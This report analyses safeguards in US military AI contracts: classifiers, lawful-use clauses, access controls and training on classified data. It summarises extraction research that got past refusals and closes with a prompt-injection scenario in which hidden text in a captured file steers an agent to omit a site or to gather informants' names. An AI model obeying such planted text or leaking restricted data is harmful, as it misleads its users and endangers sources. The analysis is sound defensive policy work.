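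Even a good classifier would interrupt legitimate work. Suppose users send a million prompts a month, of which 100 break the rules. A classifier that blocks 90% of the bad prompts and 1% of the good ones would stop 90 violations and about 10,000 legitimate requests, so more than 99% of the prompts it blocked would be legitimate. Users would complain, and whoever controls the classifier would come under pressure to loosen it. It therefore matters a great deal whether OpenAI could still exercise its "full discretion" when a customer complains.

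The Pentagon's reasons for accepting the deal are also unclear. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department, according to an account of their February meeting that the government didn't dispute. Yet a company with full control of a classifier that can block prompts has something very like a veto. The Pentagon may have expected the stack to block almost nothing it wanted to do. Amodei's memo suggests this. He wrote that Palantir had offered Anthropic and OpenAI its own classifier, and that Palantir seemed to regard it as a way to placate unhappy employees. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said that it isn't working with Palantir on defence. Alternatively, the Pentagon may object less to a developer's technical checks than to contract terms that go beyond the law.

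Khlaaf raises a different objection, that private companies shouldn't decide what limits apply in warfare, because that is the state's responsibility. By that reasoning, OpenAI's control of the stack would be troubling even if every classifier worked perfectly.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

The final contract would be most useful for understanding who controls the safeguards. The version dated 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it in the copy released to The Intercept. That section may explain whether the Pentagon can order OpenAI to change a classifier, and what happens if OpenAI refuses. OpenAI itself may not have known at first. Connie LaRossa, who leads its US national security policy, said in early March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", The Decoder reported. The two sides had three months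 to work out details, including the technical safeguards. When OpenAI claimed full discretion a few days before LaRossa spoke, the terms were not yet settled.

Cleared testers from outside both organisations would need to try the installed system on realistic tasks to find out whether the classifiers work, since the contract couldn't show this. Half the tasks would be permitted and half would cross one of the red lines, with each forbidden task resembling a permitted one as closely as a real case might. The testers would count how many violations the system caught and how much legitimate work it stopped. If it caught most surveillance tasks and rarely interfered with permitted ones, Amodei would be wrong. If it did no better than guessing, he would be right about surveillance at least, and the testers could repeat the exercise for autonomous weapons.

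Records from daily use would be harder to interpret. A year without alerts might mean that nobody tried anything forbidden or that the classifiers missed the attempts. A record of OpenAI keeping a safeguard after a commander asked to remove it would be more informative.

Until some of this evidence is public, Amodei's doubts about the surveillance and weapons limits seem better founded than OpenAI's statement that it is "confident that this cannot happen". OpenAI is relying on software that has information about only part of the situation. Still, an imperfect check that OpenAI controls is probably better than the monitor on Claude Gov, whose scores never reach Anthropic.

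### Google and xAI

Google reportedly accepted less control than OpenAI claims to have. Its agreement for classified work, signed in April 2026, requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to The Information, as quoted by 9to5Google. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's "full discretion". Google hasn't published the agreement, so the comparison is between a leaked contract term and OpenAI's description of its own deal.

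"Settings and filters" most naturally means run-time safeguards. If so, Google wouldn't have to retrain Gemini, and the model might still refuse some requests after engineers had turned every filter down. Google's ordinary cloud customers can already adjust some of Gemini's safety settings, so the provision is less unusual than it sounds. The important difference would be that Google may not refuse the changes, as the phrase "at the government's request" suggests.

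Some Google staff objected to the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and had committed to changing its filters on request. He called the deal "shameful", as Fortune (2026) reported in May. More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging Google's chief executive to reject it. They feared that Google would not be able to monitor how people used its AI on classified networks, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

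Google replied that it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Filters do little to support that commitment if the customer can have them adjusted. The arrangement's one advantage is that it leaves decisions about military use with officials who answer to Congress and the courts. Its weakness is that the organisation asking the questions also decides how strict the filter is.

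Google and OpenAI may differ less in practice than their terms do. OpenAI could use its discretion to grant every Pentagon request, and Google could be slow to make adjustments it dislikes.

Hardly anything is public about xAI's safeguards on classified networks. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained for xAI and Google contain no section on system oversight, but the government had not yet released either company's classified agreement, so this proves very little. The only other public information is that xAI agreed to loosen safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, which Scientific American also reports.

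OpenAI wrote in its February statement that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. That position would be hard to reconcile with its earlier concessions on GenAI.mil if they included loosening its filters.

### Ways to reduce refusals

An agency that wants fewer refusals can ask the developer to retrain the model, have the filters adjusted for particular groups of users, or negotiate a different usage policy. The right choice depends mainly on what causes the refusals and how many people they affect.

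Retraining makes sense when nearly everyone on the network has the same problem. Every user of a classified network handles classified documents, so it would be odd to make each office apply for permission to summarise them. A retrained model also keeps its new behaviour wherever it is installed, including on a laptop with no connection to a filter. The main drawback is that the change applies to everyone who uses that model. Training a model to be more helpful on one subject can also make it less careful about related ones. The agency can't reverse the change with a setting and has to install another model, which requires testing and approval.

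Adjusting filters by user group is more precise. The CDC could relax a biology filter for its laboratory scientists and leave it in place for its accountants, whose work doesn't require asking about pathogens. An administrator can make or undo such a change in an afternoon. However, the network must be able to identify each user, and somebody has to keep the records of their jobs up to date. Adjusting filters also won't help if the refusals come from the model's training. In that case, an alternative to full retraining is to give the model standing instructions that say the users are public health staff and describe their work. Many models take account of such instructions from the organisation that runs them.

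Changing only the usage policy takes the least work, since nobody has to build or test anything. It is enough when the model already does the work well and only the contract prohibits the use. It would not have helped the CDC, whose staff were having requests refused by the software. But a policy can handle distinctions that filters can't. Whether a search amounts to mass surveillance depends on its purpose, its scale and the people it covers, and a lawyer can ask about all of these. This is a good reason to keep a written limit even where the technical safeguards are strong.

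Before choosing, the agency should find out what is causing the refusals. Its testers could take a few hundred real tasks from the people who will use the model, record which ones are refused, and check the filter's logs to see whether each refusal came from the filter or the model. If the filter is blocking only tasks on one office's subject, retraining the model for the whole network would be excessive. The testers should also include some requests that the model ought to refuse, and run them again after any change. Otherwise, the agency would count a drop in refusals as an improvement even if the change let dangerous requests through.

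## Writing limits on use into the contract

Filters and refusals can't catch every use a developer objects to, so developers also restrict use by contract. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has insisted on an any-lawful-use clause, which replaces the developer's list of forbidden uses with a single requirement that the use be lawful.

### The any-lawful-use clause

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order covers both classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

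The clause makes a large difference because commercial usage policies forbid many things that a military may lawfully do. For example, a military cyber unit can be lawfully ordered to break into a foreign air-defence network, which would be a crime for an ordinary customer. Defense One (2026) took the clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

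Officials were making this demand before Hegseth signed the memorandum. The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an unclassified office portal, when officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

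The standard clause's wording is "not yet publicly released", according to LexBlog, a site that carries lawyers' articles, and most of what outsiders know comes from individual deals. The eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement agreed to "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that signing so many suppliers at once weakens each one's power to enforce its own policy. Civilian agencies may end up with different terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted an AI clause in February. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes it as the most comprehensive attempt so far to define AI contractors' obligations to the government.

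In June, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly go against the policy, though they can grant waivers for up to a year. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate contracts, but "it depends on the contract you write".

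### What the law already requires

An any-lawful-use clause is only as strict as the law, and the law on Anthropic's two subjects is loose in places.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department updated it in January 2023. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department must test the hardware and software and put the weapons through legal review. People who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

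The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported when the update came out. It sets no minimum amount of human judgment either. Fudan University notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross treats "appropriate" as a flexible concept. Past decisions might show what the word means in practice, but Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A more basic problem may be that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

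The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told senators in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", and in a June memorandum Trump gave the department 90 days to update it. That deadline had passed by the end of September, apparently without a published update. A contract that allows any "lawful" use may not require the Pentagon to follow the directive, because breaking a department policy isn't necessarily illegal.

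The rules on surveillance have more legal force. OpenAI's contract cites five of them, along with Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment (1791) | Bars unreasonable searches, which often means that officials need a warrant |
| Posse Comitatus Act (1878) | Generally stops troops from enforcing civilian law |
| National Security Act (1947) | Organises the intelligence agencies and makes them report to congressional committees |
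| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Generally requires a special court's approval to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence |
| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Governs how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans |

These rules mostly concern information the government collects itself or forces a company to hand over. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The court didn't decide whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker, a company that gathers them from sources such as phone apps and sells them.

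Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He is concerned that AI makes such records far more useful. If an analyst needed ten minutes to work out one person's habits from a location file, doing the same for a million people would take about 80 years of full-time work. Many copies of a model working at once might finish in days, without any change in the law.

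OpenAI was less worried because, it wrote, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and wasn't planning any. Both companies could be right, since the Pentagon's lawyers might consider mass surveillance illegal but not count analyzing purchased data as surveillance. Trump's June memorandum leaves this gap open, because it forbids only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful".

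### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's two limits apply even to uses the law allows, but their wording is imprecise. People could argue about how many Americans must be monitored before surveillance counts as "mass", or how much a human must do before a strike no longer counts as autonomous.

Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values, though he supports lawful foreign intelligence work. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models aren't reliable enough to run them, but he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but according to Amodei the Pentagon hadn't accepted. The weapons limit could therefore lapse as models improve, while the surveillance limit presumably would not.

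In their July 2025 contracts, all four developers, including Anthropic, agreed to refine their models for problems in areas such as "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the developers' close involvement casts doubt on their supposed limits. But the phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence of a broken promise, because it also covers vehicles such as driverless supply trucks.

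### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI's contract for classified networks permits "all lawful purposes" but adds limits, most of which refer back to existing law. These limits are narrower than the red lines the company announced. One red line is that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the contract, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which the Pentagon could argue is different from human control. It is hard to think of a use that this clause forbids but the Pentagon's own rules allow.

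The first version of the surveillance clause was also weak. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of U.S. persons, which seemed to allow monitoring under some constraint. The Intercept reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". On 2 March the company announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The Pentagon also agreed that the ban covers deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

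That is a real gain, because it forbids something that existing law may permit. It's odd that the Pentagon accepted it, since days earlier Anthropic had complained that the department's latest wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's amendment because it begins by invoking "applicable laws", which let the department present the limit as a restatement of its existing duties, whereas Anthropic had argued openly that the law was inadequate.

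### Google's reported terms

Google hasn't published its agreement for classified work. According to Schoon's *Google's updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for 'any lawful government purpose'*, The Information reported, apparently from an unnamed source, that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". According to eWeek, the two sides also agree that the system "should not" carry out mass surveillance inside the United States or serve autonomous weapons, for example by selecting targets, without "appropriate" oversight and control by people.

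Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" for a firm ban, and "should not" reads more like advice. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the contract would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervised it. Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its filters on request.

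### Decisions, detection and remedies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, classified | Google, classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a use is allowed? | The customer at first, but under a ban that doesn't depend on the law | Probably government lawyers; OpenAI's filters may give it some say | The government |
| Who can detect a breach? | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon, and OpenAI if its classifiers and cleared staff see enough | The Pentagon; nothing public gives Google a way to check |
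| What is the remedy? | Anthropic can complain or stop supplying new models, but can't switch off an installed one | Termination, according to OpenAI | None reported |
| What if the law or policy changes? | The limits stay | OpenAI says the limits stay; the published wording is less clear | The permission changes with the law; the two "should not" limits remain |

Even if Anthropic had learned of a breach of its usage policy, it would have had trouble complaining. The Pentagon's platform partners were the ones who had agreed to the policy, so Anthropic would probably have had to raise the breach with Palantir first.

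OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke it, "as with any contract". But many federal contracts include a standard clause that obliges the supplier to keep working until the dispute is settled, as Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. A company that stopped in protest could itself be in breach, and it would risk a bad performance record that counts against it in later bids. This rule applies to contracts under the main federal purchasing regulations. The July 2025 deals were for prototypes, which the Pentagon often buys under more flexible agreements, so OpenAI may have negotiated better termination terms, though the published extracts don't include any.

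Trump's June memorandum could make OpenAI's position harder. A classifier that blocks a commander's prompt arguably prevents use of the system, and one that OpenAI updates on its own initiative might count as an unapproved modification. The Pentagon could approve the blocking and the updates in advance. If it doesn't, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards is hard to reconcile with the president's policy.

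OpenAI's claim about future law is also stronger than the wording it published. The company says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published extracts give a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The weapons limit applies wherever policy "requires human control", with no date. If the Pentagon later removed a requirement for human control, its lawyers could argue that the limit no longer applied. Citing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act "of 1978" doesn't freeze the law either, because that is the act's name and Congress has amended it many times. An unpublished part of the contract may fix this.

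### A hard case: bought location data

Suppose an intelligence officer at a military headquarters has a data broker's file on a million phones that passed near a naval base last year, most of them belonging to Americans. The officer is looking for foreign spies and asks a model which of the phones were also at a particular consulate.

The search would probably go ahead under a bare any-lawful-use clause, because the officer has a foreign intelligence purpose and no rule clearly forbids buying the file. Google's reported terms would change little, because an officer is supervising the search and Google can't veto it.

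It's unclear whether Anthropic's ban applies here. Examining the movements of a million people sounds like mass surveillance, but the model is doing it for the kind of counterintelligence work that Amodei supports. The two sides would have to agree on what "mass surveillance" means, ideally before an officer needs an urgent answer.

OpenAI's amendment forbids deliberately tracking U.S. persons through bought data, so whether it applies depends on the officer's intention. The Pentagon could argue that the officer is deliberately tracking spies and examining the other phones only incidentally. But suppose the model returns 40 phones and the officer asks where the owner of one of them sleeps. If the owner is an American citizen, that looks like deliberate tracking, though the officer may learn the owner's nationality only from the answer.

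Part of the amendment is easier to apply. OpenAI says the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, can't use its services without a new agreement. An administrator can enforce that by not creating accounts for them, and nobody has to judge an analyst's motives. But the limit doesn't cover intelligence staff elsewhere in the military, such as the officer in this example.

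The officer might also avoid the March amendment by running the same search on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, since a broker's file need not be classified. OpenAI announced the amendment as part of its classified agreement and has described its models on GenAI.mil as supporting all lawful uses, so it isn't clear that the amendment applies there.

A better clause would replace some adjectives with numbers. For example, it might require a named lawyer's written approval before anyone searches purchased records on more than 1,000 people in the United States. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but an auditor could check compliance with it.

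### A hard case: approving targets in seconds

Suppose a model ranks 300 possible targets and gives a photograph and a short reason for each. An officer approves or rejects all of them in an hour, an average of 12 seconds per target.

The military already works at a scale where this could happen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that forces using Maven dealt with 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, according to Fudan University. That averages about one target every four minutes around the clock. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single decision.

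Anthropic's ban probably allows the 12-second review. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and here an officer approves every strike. OpenAI's contract probably allows it too, because the model isn't directing the weapon "independently". Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon wouldn't be autonomous if a person selects each target. The Pentagon might treat the ranking software as an office tool outside the directive, and then the contract's promise of rigorous testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems wouldn't cover it.

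Of the three sets of terms, Google's come closest to addressing the problem, since they mention target selection and call for "appropriate" oversight. But somebody would have to decide whether 12 seconds is appropriate, and Google has given up any veto over that decision, which makes its wording the hardest of the three for a developer to enforce.

Review time matters because a hurried reviewer misses errors. If 15 of the 300 targets are wrong and the officer catches a third of the mistakes, ten wrong strikes go ahead. An officer who caught 90% would let through one or two. None of the three texts distinguishes between these officers. Fudan University suggests a more useful test, which requires adequate information, enough time, real authority to refuse, and a record of the decision. A contract could require the system to log how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target.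 An officer's approval of all 300 targets should prompt an inquiry.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability, since officers answer to an elected president and Congress, and nobody elected Amodei or Altman. The Pentagon also argues on practical grounds that a headquarters using three models under three usage policies would have to remember what each one allowed, and that a company could change its policy with the next model. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their limits. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy, and the call Michael described was a way to relax a limit.

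Amodei accepts much of the democratic argument, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he claims that a company may still decide what to sell. A tyre maker can refuse to certify its tyres above a certain speed without deciding how police conduct chases. The comparison fits the weapons limit well, because Anthropic knows a lot about how its models fail, but it fits the surveillance limit less well, because an AI company has no special authority on constitutional rights.

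Suppliers have turned down military work before and still won defence contracts later. Google declined to seek further contracts on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, after thousands of employees objected. Within three years it had won other defence and intelligence work, including maintenance projects for the Navy and Air Force, as Trope recounts.

The two positions are compatible as long as the government has other suppliers and doesn't punish a company for refusing. When Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, Anthropic's refusal had some of the force of a veto, and Hegseth had reason to dislike it. Now that several companies have agreed to lawful use, a refusal hinders the Pentagon much less and also protects the public much less, because the Pentagon can give the same task to another model.

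A company's contract is therefore a poor place for a limit meant to bind the whole military. Amodei seems to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that he acknowledged private companies can't keep deciding these questions in the long term and said Congress must set the limits. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

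## Controlling who can use the model and what information it can reach

A contract limits what people may do with a model, but agencies use access controls to decide who can log in and which files the model can read when answering each user. Most networks already had these controls for documents and databases. A model makes them harder to enforce because it can read thousands of files quickly and pass on the substance of a file without showing the file to anyone.

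### Why a clearance isn't enough

Because access also depends on need to know, agencies divide much of their most sensitive intelligence into compartments, each with its own list of readers. One compartment might cover what a satellite can detect, and another the reports of a single spy. If an agency connected a model to every compartment and let anyone with a top secret clearance ask it questions, people could get information from compartments they aren't allowed to read. Fortune (2024) mentioned a related worry that generative AI models used by spy agencies may contain personal data that officers have no authority to see.

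A model can also infer secret information by combining unclassified documents. For example, a naval base might have three unclassified records: a food order for 140 people for 80 days, a notice closing the harbour channel on Tuesday night, and a newsletter that moves a family event forward to Monday. Together they suggest when a submarine will leave and how long it will be away. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the items don't reveal separately.

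The tedium of comparing documents by hand used to give some protection against people piecing together sensitive information. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs, too many for a person to compare, but a model can search a large collection for connections in minutes. Pentagon officials have told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that models could combine unclassified training data and unintentionally produce classified information (Cody, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*). The user is allowed to read every document involved, so checking permissions wouldn't prevent this, and someone has to review the model's answers.

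### The controls, from login to release

The system first has to identify the user. Pentagon staff generally log in with a smart card, and a directory can record each person's clearance, compartments and job. The model should then work with only that person's permissions. If it instead has one account that can open everything and is trained to keep secrets from people who aren't authorized to see them, access depends on that training, which a reworded question may get past. Agents that work for a whole team need a further rule, and the safest is to give them only the permissions that every member of the team shares.

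Access also has to be controlled for each document. Most workplace systems supply a model with documents through retrieval, in which software searches an index, picks the passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt. The software has to check the user's permissions before the model receives the passages. Each passage must therefore keep the access rules of its source document, and the software should compare those rules with the current directory, because an older copy may still list someone who has left the project.

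Sessions also need to stay separate. The software around a model may save chats, share project folders or reuse earlier answers. If a colleague's chat about a restricted compartment ends up in a shared folder, the next person to open the folder can read it without opening the original documents. One sensible rule is that a session takes on the restrictions of all the material loaded into it and keeps them until it closes. An analyst who then wants help with an unclassified memo has to start a new session, which is a minor inconvenience.

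For agents, the agency also has to choose which tools the model may call, such as searching a database, running code or sending email. An agent that can send email may pass a wrong or improper answer to a hundred people before anyone notices, while one that can only read may give it to one person. GenAI.mil seems to have been quite restrictive about this. An official told Vincent in September 2026, "I can't build agents." But a photo caption in the same article describes the portal's task force teaching sailors to build agents in July, so the official may have meant agents that act in other software, or the rules may differ between users.

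The model's answer also needs a classification marking. People who summarise classified documents must carry the markings over to the summary, and software can do this for a model by applying the strictest marking of any passage in the prompt. This method will often mark answers too high, since a summary that uses only the unclassified paragraph of a secret report will be marked secret. It can also mark them too low, as in the submarine example, where unclassified passages produced a classified answer. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force's AI strategy gives priority to automating this kind of separation between security levels, so that troops don't lose access to information they need.

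Finally, someone has to review anything that leaves for a less classified network. Filters can search the text for code names and classification markings, but a model's paraphrase may contain neither and still reveal classified information. The reviewer therefore needs to see the sources beside the summary. If an office produces 200 summaries a day for release and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take more than 33 hours of work a day. The office will have to hire reviewers, release less or check less carefully.

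On unclassified networks, these controls protect data such as medical and personnel files, but users may also type in classified information. Cody argues that a friendly chat window makes people less cautious, and cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational software than to humans or questionnaires. The research supports his argument only loosely, because disclosing personal matters isn't the same as pasting classified text into the wrong system. Still, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil has well over a million users, and if one in ten thousand made that mistake in a year, there would be more than a hundred leaks.

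### One question, two ways of storing the answer

Suppose an analyst has access to compartment A, which holds satellite images of a foreign missile site. She asks why test launches stopped in March. The images show only an empty launch pad. The explanation is in compartment B, which she can't access. It holds reports from a spy at the factory, who wrote that a fuel leak had ruined the engines.

If B sits in a searchable index, the software checks her permissions and leaves out the spy's reports before the model sees any text. The model has only the images, so it answers that the pad has been empty since early March and the cause is unknown. She may not realise that this answer is incomplete. The system could tell her that it withheld two documents, but this would reveal that someone has a source on the subject. It might be better to alert the official who controls B, who can decide whether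 she now needs access.

The software needs to remove documents the user isn't allowed to see before the model reads them. If it only removes the forbidden citations afterwards, the answer may still attribute the pause to a fuel leak.

Now suppose the developer has trained the model on B. The software retrieves no document when she asks her question, so it has no permission to check. The model may reply that a fuel leak is the likely cause. Neither she nor a reviewer can tell whether that came from the spy's reports or from general knowledge about rockets, and the access log will have no record of her opening anything from B. She might put the sentence in a report for an allied government, marked only for compartment A. If the foreign government obtained the report, the spy could be in danger.

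An administrator can delete a report from an index in a minute, but the only sure way to remove it from a model trained on it is to go back to a version from before that training and train again without the report.

The agency could restrict the trained model to people with access to everything in its training data. That works for one compartment, but ten compartments can be combined in 1,023 ways, and no agency will train a model for each combination. The agency might instead train a small set of add-on weights for each compartment and load only the sets a user has permission for. Someone would have to test how well several sets work together.

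### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models could read classified documents but not learn from them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The companies would train a copy of the model in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials intended to test first how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

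All this comes from one unnamed defence official describing a plan. The blacked-out "refinement" work in the OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained could be training on secret reports, or something as minor as reducing refusals.

The Pentagon understandably wants this because a model trained on accounts of past operations might give more accurate and detailed answers about similar situations, as Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* points out. Training can also teach skills that a few retrieved passages may not convey, such as reading the abbreviations in intercepted messages.

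Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the main risk is inside the department. The public wouldn't have access to these models, he said, but if the whole department shared one, staff could receive information above their clearance. The same risk applies to staff who have a high enough clearance but lack access to the relevant compartment.

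### How much training data do models reveal?

This danger is more serious the more readily a model reproduces what it learned. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form, and someone has extracted the text if the model reproduces it. A model can memorise texts that nobody manages to extract.

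Large commercial models can reproduce long stretches of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 didn't refuse, and they reproduced 76.8% and 70.3%. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Most attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while an intelligence report would not.

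Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned four small models, which means they trained finished models further on new material. The new material contained 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text just before a planted value and counted how often the value appeared in the reply.

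The models almost never revealed values that appeared once in their training data. With ten repetitions, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64.4% of the values and Gemma 2 2B revealed 88.1%. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers retrained Gemma 2 on different numbers of copies of 50 values. It revealed none of them with one copy, 36% with five and 98% with fifty.

They also tried differentially private training, which caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise. They recovered nothing from the resulting models in 9,600 tests, but the models were less useful. The scores below come from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 33%.

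| Model | Repetitions at which at least half the values came out | Score after ordinary training | Score after private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached at 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The zero is encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee behind it is weak for facts that recur. The researchers set the privacy parameter, epsilon, to 5. Apart from a tiny allowance, this means adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148. For 50 copies of the same fact, the limit rises to e²⁵⁰, which is too large to offer any protection in practice. The evidence of protection at 50 copies therefore comes only from the attacks the researchers tried, and a more determined attacker might do better.

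Some classified facts recur across reports. A spy's code name, for example, could appear in every report that the spy's handlers file. Intelligence reports also tend to follow standard formats, so a curious insider could guess the text that leads up to a name. But Noor and colleagues tested models with one or two billion weights, far smaller than anything the Pentagon would want to train. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 to 12 billion weights revealed more personal data than smaller models even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning consistently increased the amount in the smaller models, but not in the larger ones. The table above therefore doesn't provide a reliable estimate of a frontier model's leak rate.

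Some published figures are too high. Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that it counted matches as short as five words, when researchers normally require about 37, and that its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages it was trying to recover. For a book of 300 excerpts, the method would also generate about a hundred times as much text as the book contains, enough for some five-word matches to occur by chance.

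The 37-word standard is too lenient for secrets, though it suits copyright disputes, where the question is whether the model copied a passage. "The raid starts at dawn on Friday" is only seven words long, and a paraphrase would do just as much harm. An agency should test whether the model reveals the fact in any wording when it has no access to the source. *TRAP* (2026) uses a similar design. It fine-tunes a model on sensitive documents, takes the documents away and asks the model to fill in details such as a patient's diagnosis.

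Training the model to refuse questions about B wouldn't solve the problem either. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then recovered pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training. Later training for a harmless purpose, such as reducing refusals, could likewise cause the model to output secrets it had previously withheld.

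Given this evidence, the Pentagon would do better to keep compartmented reports in an index and train a shared model only on material that all its users may read.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Permission checks limit what an agent can read, but they don't guarantee that it will do what its user asked. A model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that is phrased as an instruction. Developers train models to ignore such sentences, but this doesn't always work.

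Suppose an officer asks an agent to summarise 40 files from a captured laptop. In one of them, the laptop's owner has written a line in white text on a white page, asking any AI system to leave out a certain warehouse. The officer can't see the line, and the summary omits the warehouse. If the agent can also search other databases and send email, a different hidden line might lead it to collect the names of informants and add them to a report for a partner agency.

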